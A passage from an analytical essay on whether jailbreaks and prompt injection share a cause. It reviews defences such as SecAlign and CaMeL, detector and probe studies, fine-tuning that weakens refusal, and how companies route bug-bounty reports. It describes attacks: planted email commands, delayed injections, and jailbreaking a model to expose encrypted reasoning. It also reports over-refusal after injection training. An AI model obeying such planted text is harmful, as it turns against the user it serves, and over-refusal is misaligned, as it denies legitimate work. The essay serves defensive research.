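That last condition matters because, with the rule in the system prompt, a harmful request conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction that the model can read, just as the invoice email conflicts with the bookkeeper's request. The experiment therefore turns a question about content into one about authority. Guo and colleagues similarly suggest that the model has become better at resolving conflicts between a request and the safety rules. A similar improvement on the nerve-agent question with an empty system prompt would be much better evidence of a common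 cause, because the model would have to rely on a rule stored in its weights.

Another of their results does look like the work of a single threshold. Some of the training examples were harmless requests rewritten to look forbidden, and the model lost its reward if it refused them. Leaving these out changed four average scores, for all of which higher is better:

| Training examples | Resolving conflicts | Following allowed requests | Safety | Helpfulness |
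|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.957 | 0.773 |
| Without the disguised harmless requests | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.974 | 0.613 |

Without those examples, the model became slightly more resistant and much less useful on both sides. The one-threshold model in the previous section would behave this way, so the training probably shifts a general willingness to comply. But most tests of conflict resolution involve a conflict between a user and a system or developer message, so they don't show whether the same willingness determines what an agent does with a command in a tool result.

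The perfect score on the internal injection test also comes from a fixed set of attacks. In a separate test, 127 paid workers could keep revising their attempts to make a model break simple rules. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with GPT-5-Mini and on 11.7% with the retrained model.

### Training against injections alone

Carry-over would be easier to interpret if the training involved no harmful content and no refusals. SecAlign, a defence discussed in the previous section, comes close to this. In a typical example from the revised version by Chen and colleagues, the prompt asks for a recipe and gives the name of a dish, followed by a planted question about the history of yoga. The model learns to prefer giving the recipe to answering the planted question.

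The researchers first have the original model produce both answers, one to each question on its own. They then train a copy to minimise

loss = −log σ( *β* [ log(π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − log(π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*)) ] )

Here *x* is the whole input, *y*⁺ is the recipe and *y*⁻ is the history lesson. The copy gives an answer probability π, and the original model gives it probability π₀. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how strongly the loss responds to a change in these probabilities. The loss falls when the copy becomes more likely than the original model to give the recipe, or less likely to give the history lesson. Both answers are helpful and harmless, so the history lesson is wrong only because of where the question came from.

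If this training made a model refuse the nerve-agent question more often, the increase would be hard to explain without some shared mechanism. Whether the training has this effect is an open question. *StruQ* (2024) says its method isn't designed to stop jailbreaks, *SecAlign* (2024) says its method can't, and Chen and colleagues treat jailbreaks as out of scope. These statements describe the limits of each defence but aren't measurements of its effect on refusal.

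Li and Zhao's test from the previous section comes closest to measuring whether security training also improves refusal. Most models trained with StruQ or the original SecAlign became worse at stopping a mixture of attacks that included disguised harmful requests. If anything, the training seems to have damaged refusal, though the attacks were too mixed to be sure.

SecAlign's benefits do extend to new tasks when the attack is still an injection. Training Llama-3.3-70B on everyday requests like the recipe reduced the success rate of attacks in InjecAgent's poisoned tool results from 53.8% to 0.5%. But *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) found a gap when it tested the same defended model on planted instructions meant to take effect only after a later, harmless message from the user. The model resisted every ordinary injection and never acted on a delayed one when it first read it, but in 11.8%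 of 2,002 test conversations it carried out the delayed instruction once the user's message arrived. By then, the instruction was part of the conversation history instead of the newly arrived data. Since the defence can fail when the same command moves to another part of the input, it may not work against a request that the user makes openly.

*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) comes close to running the test that the opening section proposed for a built-in barrier. Its models suppress attention to text from the least trusted source, whatever the text says. The researchers placed jailbreaks from a public collection in that source, next to a harmless task. None worked on any of the three models with the barrier, while 41.04% succeeded on an ordinary Mistral-7B. The three models had not been trained against jailbreaks.

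This is a form of carry-over, but it works because the jailbreaks came from an untrusted source. A defense that suppresses instructions based on their source gives the model no reason to resist the same text from the user. The result is consistent with the example of the emailed harassment command, which a model can reject solely because the email has no authority to give it commands.

### Detectors built for one failure

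Many companies also run a separate classifier that looks for attacks. If the two failures looked alike, a detector built for one should catch the other. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared several detectors on 18 public collections of attacks and harmless text. Llama Guard looks for harmful content, ProtectAI's detector looks for injections, and PromptGuard 2 looks for injections and jailbreaks. The table shows the share of each kind of text that they flagged:

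| Detector | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 73.6% | 8.0% | 4.2% |

Llama Guard and ProtectAI's detector get nearly opposite results on plain harmful requests, but the results in the table don't divide neatly between content safety and security. Llama Guard missed most jailbreaks, although they seek the same kind of content as the plain requests. ProtectAI's detector missed 92% of indirect injections, although it was built to find injections. The wording of an attack seems to affect detection at least as much as the type of failure the attack is meant to cause. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) also supports this, since its pattern-based detector caught about 92% of injections that openly told the model to disregard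 its instructions but only about 37% of subtler ones.

These detectors read only the text, so they can't reveal what the attacked model represents. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, also trained a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. In one test, the probe's training left out only the collection on which Fomin then tested it. In the other, it left out every collection of that category:

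| Category tested | Accuracy with one collection left out | Accuracy with the whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |

A probe trained on none of the three collections of indirect injections did almost as well on them as one trained on two of the three. This could mean that Llama represents injections and other attacks in a similar way. But the first probe's training data included mixed collections in which some prompts try to override instructions, so it wasn't trained on content-safety failures alone.

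The drop for plain harmful requests suggests that the probe may have learned to detect attempts to manipulate the model, which are present in jailbreaks and many injections but not in blunt harmful requests. This would also fit the results of Wallace and colleagues, whose model became more cautious about jailbreak-like wording. Such a signal would be a real overlap between the two failures, but a probe that relied on it would miss both the plainly worded nerve-agent question and a politely worded invoice email.

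Accidental features of the data may also have influenced these results. Fomin found that a classifier could identify which collection a prompt came from, with 96.6% accuracy, using the model's internal features. The attack probe recognised 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks in Llama-3.1-8B and none of them in Qwen-3.5-2B. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) traces part of the apparent success of probes in agents to the position, length and formatting of the text.

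Carry-over is much better when the attacks are closely related. *BASIS* (2026) trained probes on one of six styles of injection against Qwen3-8B and tested them on the others. Their log-loss, a measure of error, was typically between 0.15 and 0.27, compared with 0.69 for a probe that always guessed 50%.

Content filters also give agents only modest protection against injections. On tasks that *INFUSE* selected because agents were especially vulnerable, attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time without a defence. Adding either of two content filters, Llama Guard or Qwen Guard, lowered this to about 44%. Explicitly telling the agent not to obey injected commands worked much better, lowering it to 14.3%.

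### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Some defences against injection leave the model as it is and change the software around it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, settles what an agent will do before any untrusted text can influence the plan. If the bookkeeper asks for a summary of the new mail, it works roughly like this:

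1. A planning model reads the bookkeeper's request, but not the emails. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, has them summarised and displays the summary.
2. Ordinary software runs the program one step at a time.
3. When a step requires reading an email, the software passes the text to a second model that has no tools. This model can only return a value, such as a summary or an address.
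4. The software keeps a record of where each value came from and who is allowed to see it.
5. Before each tool call, the software checks these records against rules that people wrote in advance.

Only the second model reads the invoice email. The email might trick that model into writing a false summary, but the program has no step that sends mail, so it can't email the invoices to anyone.

The records matter when the bookkeeper's request depends on something in an email. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant to send the invoices to the address in the accountant's latest message. A thief who forges that message can change the address but not the plan. The software has recorded that the address came from an email, so a rule can require the bookkeeper's approval before invoices go there. But a plan made in advance works poorly when an agent has to discover what to do from the material it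 reads, as the coding agent does when it follows a project's README file.

None of this affects which requests the model refuses. The nerve-agent question comes from the bookkeeper, and answering it requires no untrusted data. When the bookkeeper asks for harassing messages to a former colleague, the recipient and the purpose both come from the assistant's own user, so the request passes the checks. In both cases, the model itself still has to refuse.

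Some security defences track where a piece of text came from, which software can do without understanding the text. Content safety has no exact equivalent, because software can't determine whether an answer is harmful without some judgement of what the answer means. There is also no outside channel to block, because the model can produce the harmful answer from its own weights.

Developers have partial substitutes. They can remove dangerous material from the training data, but this also takes knowledge away from legitimate users, and the model may still infer some of what was removed. They can limit the model to a list of approved answers, which would give a guarantee but make it useless for most purposes. They can also filter the model's answers, but the filter can also make mistakes.

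Wallace and colleagues' comparison with older software illustrates the difference. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form that expects ordinary data, such as a name. Programmers prevent this by making the database treat all form input as data. This does not stop an employee with full access from deliberately running a harmful query.

Defences that depend on a model's judgement offer no comparable guarantee, and attackers who adapt their methods have broken defences against both kinds of failure. Their success doesn't show that the defences fail for the same reason. Any system that learns from examples will get some inputs wrong, and an attacker who can keep trying will look for them. Spam filters and face-recognition systems both have this weakness, but that isn't evidence that they work the same way inside.

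### What fine-tuning damages

Companies often fine-tune finished models, which means training them further on their own data. If this weakens both refusal and resistance to prompt injection, that may also point to a shared cause. Even harmless data can weaken refusal. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work in which fine-tuning on two general-purpose instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, made GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat give more harmful responses.

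In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the models. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five harmless datasets. In 84 of these, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. The Alpaca dataset usually had this effect, but school maths problems had it in only one of the eight models.

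The researchers trained probes to recognise harmful requests in the original models, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before, even in a version that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. But just before the reply, versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others. Versions whose compliance had risen more tended to keep less separation (rank correlation −0.87).

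The fine-tuned models could therefore still recognise harm, but they refused less often when they did. Zhao and colleagues had found a similar pattern after training a model to accept harmful requests. The two failures might share a general readiness to comply, which would act at the damaged step between recognising harm and refusing.

An injection test on the same 138 versions would be a good way to find out. If the same readiness to comply causes both failures, the versions trained on Alpaca should obey more planted commands than those trained on maths problems. Cao and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run three times with different random seeds. For four of the 40 combinations of model and dataset in the main experiments, some runs crossed the 10-point threshold and others didn't. Comparing injection resistance between runs within each of these four combinations would be an even closer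 test, because the runs share the same original model and dataset.

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning models for agent work also made them more likely to carry out harmful tasks and less likely to refuse them. They could counteract this by starting the agent's response with a short text that steered it towards refusing harmful requests, and the agent still performed well on harmless tasks. The harmful tasks are like the harassment request, so we can learn little from this about the invoice email.

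*CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) offers uncertain evidence that fine-tuning can cause both kinds of damage at once. After fine-tuning on imitation malicious data about computer security, seven models scored lower in every category of a security test. Their scores for resisting prompt injection fell most, from 0.80–0.95 to 0.15–0.40. That drop may partly reflect weaker refusal, because the training data was itself harmful and the test strengthened its attacks with methods also common in jailbreaks, such as encoding a request or spreading it over several turns.

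### Do the two failure rates move together?

Comparing the two failure rates across models or model versions is the least direct test. GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5-Mini-R are an unusually good pair to compare because the researchers know what changed between them. Both failures were rarer in GPT-5-Mini-R, although the content-safety result depended on rules in the system prompt.

Pairs of rates for different models are harder to find, but two of the studies above share two models. Before any fine-tuning, Cao and colleagues' version of Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of plain harmful requests, and Gemma-3-12B complied with 7.3%. In *INFUSE*, planted commands succeeded 22.0% of the time against Llama and 18.7% against Gemma. Gemma was about ten times as likely to comply with a harmful request, but slightly harder to hijack. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, and the harmful requests did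 not include jailbreaks. Still, if the models differed only in how obedient they were, Gemma should also have been easier to hijack.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, are a natural place to look for more pairs, but they need careful reading because the software around a model strongly affects how often injections succeed. *INFUSE* took 456 attacks that had worked on agents with a simple command-line setup and repeated them in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same models and tasks. Only 22.4% worked again. Some would probably have failed on any second attempt, since models don't respond identically each time, but a drop this large could easily hide a real difference between two companies' models.

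Comparing successive versions of one company's model avoids some of this problem if the company keeps its tests the same. But refusal training, injection training and general ability usually all change between versions, so a fall in both failure rates would have several possible explanations.

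## Should one team or two be responsible for the two failures?

Before they had language models, internet companies had two groups of specialists for dealing with misuse. Trust-and-safety teams deal with people who use a service to harm others. They write the rules for users, build classifiers to detect violations, review complaints and close accounts. Application-security teams deal with people who turn a service against its users or its owner. They start from a threat model, an account of who might attack, what they could reach and what damage would follow. They also limit what each program may do, take reports of vulnerabilities from outside researchers and make sure engineers fix them.

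The bookkeeper's assistant needs both kinds of work. If the bookkeeper uses it to harass a former colleague, a trust-and-safety team can suspend the account. But suspending the account after the invoice email would punish the victim. An application-security team could make the assistant ask before it sends anything outside the firm. That check would give the bookkeeper a chance to stop the invoices, but it wouldn't stop the harassment, because the bookkeeper would approve those messages.

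A chatbot that only writes text mostly creates work for trust and safety teams. Security specialists had more to do once developers began building products around language models. According to Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, Riley Goodside first publicised prompt injection in 2022, and Kai Greshake introduced the indirect kind in 2023. In October 2023, Google began paying outsiders to find faults in its generative AI. Its vice presidents for trust and safety and for privacy, safety and security engineering announced this in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* (Richardson and Hansen, 2023).

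### A dispute over names

Specialists disagree about whether a jailbreak is a kind of prompt injection. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. Its 2025 edition described jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Judging by Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), the August 2026 edition defines prompt injection just as broadly, as any input, from a legitimate user or an attacker, that changes the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend.

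This breadth suits OWASP's readers, who mostly build applications on models that other companies trained. OWASP advises them to assume that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail, and to restrict what the model may do and where its output can go. Developers can take those precautions without knowing which kind of attack to expect.

The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", wants to keep it separate from jailbreaking. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. His definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, depend on what the attacker exploits. He counts an attack as injection only if it targets an application that joins untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model.

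Sander Schulhoff, who runs the prompt-hacking competition HackAPrompt, used to regard jailbreaking as a subset of injection. He changed his mind after an online discussion that included Willison and Greshake. He now attributes injection mainly to the architecture of language models, and jailbreaking to both architecture and training. This probably understates the role of training in injection, since Chen and colleagues made a model much harder to hijack by retraining it.

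Schulhoff's own example shows how the categories can overlap. A website recommends books to visitors who describe their personality, and one visitor instead types an instruction to write a threat against the president. The method is injection, because the visitor overrides the developer's prompt, but the result is content that refusal training should prevent.

The label can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose a user talks a model with no system prompt into answering the nerve-agent question. This is a jailbreak by Willison's definition. If the operator then adds a system message prohibiting weapons advice, the same words from the user also override a trusted instruction. The system message may make the attack harder, but we can't infer from the label which part of the model fails.

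The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2, 2025) avoids some of this trouble by classifying the attacker's route and goal separately. It distinguishes attacks that a user makes directly from indirect injections, which reach the model through material the attacker controls. The attacker's goal may be to disrupt the system, corrupt its output or behaviour, extract private information, or enable misuse. A jailbreak is a direct attack meant to get around restrictions on the model's output. The table in the opening section similarly separates the source of a request from its content.

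### The confused deputy

Security engineers can also describe the invoice email as a case of the confused deputy, a term the programmer Norm Hardy introduced in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. A user named the billing file as the place to put the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler used its own permission to do so on the user's behalf, without distinguishing that permission from the user's.

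The UK's National Cyber Security Centre applied this idea to language models in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). It describes a model as an inherently confusable deputy and says prompt injection has no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection. The centre therefore advises designers to make attacks less likely and less damaging instead of waiting for a complete fix.

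The comparison to Hardy's confused deputy fits the invoice email well. The thief has no access to the bookkeeper's mail, but the assistant does, and it uses that access on the thief's behalf. The comparison doesn't fit the harassing messages. The bookkeeper is entitled to send email, and the assistant knows whose request it is carrying out, so it isn't confused about authority. It should still have refused, and Hardy's account doesn't explain why a program would need to refuse an authorized request.

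### Where companies send reports

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting faults, are public evidence of how companies divide work on content safety and security. They show which reports a company rewards and where it sends the rest, but not how it organises its staff.

OpenAI has moved furthest from a simple division between safety and security. Earlier rules for its security bounty excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI (2025) also left them out of its policy for assigning CVEs, the public identifiers for software vulnerabilities. In March 2026, the company opened a public Safety Bug Bounty alongside the security one (OpenAI, 2026). The safety programme accepts reports of a typical security failure, third-party prompt injection, if the attack hijacks a victim's agent at least half the time.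 Staff from both programmes assess reports and can transfer them between the two.

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty still excludes jailbreaks, though the company runs private campaigns on particular harms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that could get GPT-5.5 to answer all five of the program's biology safety questions. The security bounty can pay much more, up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

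Microsoft takes both kinds of report through one portal but treats them differently. It rates an injection as critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions as that user, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click on something, the rating drops to important. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2024), Microsoft's Andrew Paverd described the severity scale as focused on security issues "at the moment". Content problems still get no severity rating, and Microsoft decides only whether to investigate them.

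Under Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, the category that includes injection pays up to $8,000. Content problems typically earn nothing. Injections with no security impact on anyone but the attacker also typically earn nothing, and Microsoft makes the same exclusion for the workplace version of Copilot. This rule separates reports by who is harmed, regardless of the attacker's method.

In October 2025, Google moved AI faults from its abuse bounty into a dedicated AI programme with one reward table for abuse and security. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, direct content-based safety concerns to each product's feedback tool. The tool records details, such as the model version, that Google's AI safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes Google as including jailbreaks among these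 content-based concerns.

Press accounts conflict on whether Google's AI bug bounty program covers prompt injections. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists them as out of scope, but according to the news site heise online, Google accepts injections that the victim can't see and that change the victim's account. SecurityWeek most likely meant injections that only affect what the model writes.

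Anthropic limits its security bounty to infrastructure and code, and gives a separate email address for jailbreaks and other model-safety reports. In the May 2026 policy, Anthropic doesn't name prompt injection but welcomes reports of ways to bypass the prompt that its coding agent, Claude Code, shows before running a command. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works across a wide range of questions and reveals detailed information about biological threats.

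Applied to the bookkeeper's assistant, these rules would send reports to the following places:

| Company | It answers the nerve-agent question after a jailbreak | It forwards the invoices because of the email | It sends the harassing messages for the bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Product feedback | AI bounty, probably | Product feedback, probably |
| OpenAI | Outside the public bounties | Safety bounty, if it works at least half the time | Safety bounty, if the harm is plausible and material |
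| Microsoft | Security portal, as "AI derived harm" | Copilot bounty | Security portal, probably as "AI derived harm" |
| Anthropic | Address for model safety | Unclear | Address for model safety, probably |

The harmful agent request in the last column does not clearly fit any category. OpenAI's category for agents that take potentially harmful actions comes closest, but it would also cover an accident. Most of Microsoft's content categories concern what a model writes, although one also mentions capabilities that make harmful activities much easier. Even the nerve-agent answer does not qualify for the special rewards at Anthropic and OpenAI, because those are for biology and a nerve agent is a chemical weapon.

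### Different attackers, different measures

The best argument for two teams is that they would face different attackers. A jailbreaker can keep trying until something works, but usually has an account that the company can watch and close. An attack with a 5% chance of success takes about 20 attempts on average, so a low success rate gives little protection unless somebody notices the failures. The sender of the invoice email may have no account with the company. If the email reached 1,000 similar assistants, the same 5% rate would produce about 50 thefts, even though each assistant read it only once. OpenAI's 50% rule would exclude this attack. The rule helps staff who have to reproduce reports, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the attack is.

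Severity also depends on different facts for the two failures. The harm in an answer depends partly on what it adds to public knowledge. Google (2023) excluded harmful answers that were already available online, and Microsoft's category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content has a similar condition. The severity of the invoice attack depends on whose data left the firm and how much the bookkeeper had to do for the attack to work. A single list of priorities would need some way to compare these harms, and counting incidents wouldn't provide one. According to Infosecurity Magazine, injection wouldn't make OWASP's top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP thinks this is partly because teams work hard to stop it.

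The remedies differ too. Anthropic uses real-time classifiers to block dangerous uses and more powerful offline ones to look for jailbreak attempts. It exempts some users from the blocking classifiers after checking their organisation, security and compliance with its policies. Exemptions make sense for content, because a legitimate laboratory may need answers that a stranger shouldn't get. But a customer is unlikely to ask for a security exemption that lets strangers' emails direct its assistant.

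Companies' stated reasons for excluding jailbreaks from bounties are less convincing as reasons for separate teams. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, gave three:

1. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess.
2. It is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are duplicates, and Google rewards only the first report.
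3. A model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so complete mitigation may be infeasible.

Only the first reason separates jailbreaks from injections. Attackers can also reword an injection endlessly, as the automated tools that He and colleagues tested did. OpenAI's point about discrete bugs doesn't separate the two either, because the model's tendency to obey emails isn't a discrete bug. The route by which the invoices left may be one, and engineers can close it without changing the model.

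So these reasons mostly support separating faults that engineers can fix in software from faults that need retraining. The security process seems to work for the AI faults it accepts. Brown and Jaycox write that about one in six of more than 140 reports led a product team to make a change, similar to the rate across Google's wider bounty programme.

### One model, two owners

The main argument for a single team is that there is only one model to train. If a security team asks for training against injections, the trust-and-safety team gets the same new weights and any side effects. Wallace and colleagues found over-refusal after such training, as did Li and Zhao. A test that measured only how often injections succeed wouldn't detect it.

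Some attacks also combine a content-safety weakness with a security weakness. In August 2026, Willison described research on the encrypted reasoning that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return to developers. The researchers passed a strong model's reasoning trace to a weaker model from the same company and jailbroke the weaker model into writing it out in plain text. This worked because models in the same family shared an encryption key. A trust-and-safety team looking only at the weaker model might have considered the jailbreak trivial, while a security team looking only at the encryption might have missed that a jailbreak could expose the text.

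The same researchers found an injection that exploited the shared key. They tricked a model into reasoning about sending data to an outside server, then gave the encrypted trace to another model, which was much more likely to follow instructions that arrived this way. Willison attributes this to models treating their own reasoning as almost beyond question, which fits the role-confusion account. The companies acknowledged the report, and the researchers could no longer reproduce the attacks.

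Content decisions can also require security expertise. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled both for everyone. Anthropic understood the order to be about a jailbreak of Fable. Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Willison, disputed that it was a jailbreak. She said Fable had refused to review some code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and the testers then turned its output into scripts for testing the fixes. She considered this routine defensive work. Whether it was a content-safety failure depends on what Anthropic meant Fable to refuse, and deciding that sensibly requires knowing how programmers repair vulnerable code.

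The harassing messages show how two teams can both miss a case. A security team may find nothing wrong, because the user is authorised and the assistant stayed within its permissions. A trust-and-safety team may miss the problem if it tests refusals only in chat, because many models refuse less often when they have tools. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* have a useful category for such cases, the abuse risk, which they define as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when used in an unexpected way. Unlike a security loophole, which needs a fix, an abuse risk is often part of the feature, so Google keeps the feature and adds protections against large-scale exploitation. For an email assistant, that could mean limiting how many messages it sends to one person who hasn't replied.

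### Safety and security as disciplines

In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), Qi and colleagues argue more broadly for cooperation between the two disciplines. They define safety as preventing a system from harming the world around it, and security as protecting the system against malicious outsiders. They propose a common framework because the disciplines developed separately and use the same words differently, and they want people who manage AI risks to consider both perspectives.

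On these definitions, a jailbreak belongs to both disciplines, because an attacker defeats the system's protections and the result may harm other people. The invoice email also belongs to both. The framework therefore supports cooperation but doesn't assign either failure to one team. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), Lin, Sun and Shroff emphasize the boundary between the disciplines more, though they also describe how a failure of one kind can lead to the other. Their position is compatible with Qi and colleagues', since two groups can cooperate closely and still have separate responsibilities.

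### What depends on the mechanism

Most of the case for two teams would hold even if one component of the model caused both failures. The provider still couldn't close the thief's account, because the thief doesn't have one. The bookkeeper would still be the victim in one case and the culprit in the other, and engineers could still block outgoing mail without retraining the model. Hospitals similarly have separate departments for diseases that share a cause, because the patients need different care.

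Part of the case for one team doesn't depend on whether the two failures share a mechanism. Training a model to change one behaviour can also change another, even when the two share no mechanism. Both teams therefore need to test every new version of the model for both failures, with and without tools, and agree on how many legitimate requests it may refuse. A named person or team also needs to be responsible for harmful agent requests, whatever causes the model to carry them out.

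Whether the two failures share a mechanism matters most for deciding who should direct the training. In the one-threshold model from the section on instruction-following, a single willingness to comply governs both failures. If the trust-and-safety team lowers the threshold to stop jailbreaks, the assistant also ignores more of the file instructions that users want it to follow. If the security team then raises it to make the assistant useful again, jailbreaks return. Two teams with separate targets would keep undoing each other's work, so one group would have to control the threshold. If each failure had its own threshold, each team could adjust its own and check occasionally for side effects.

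A shared mechanism would also make each team's findings more useful to the other. A new jailbreak would be a reason to look for a matching injection, and a monitor that reads the model's activations might serve both teams. Without a shared mechanism, a company that relied on jailbreak tests to judge its agents could miss the invoice email. The evidence so far doesn't justify substituting jailbreak tests for injection tests, since even protection against one source of injections may not carry over to another.

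OpenAI currently runs two programmes that can pass reports to each other, which seems sensible while the mechanism is uncertain. The specialists stay separate, and an outside researcher doesn't need to know which of them should handle a fault. The weak point is that OpenAI publicly excludes jailbreaks, so a researcher who finds one that also works from inside an email may not realise that the email attack is eligible for a reward.
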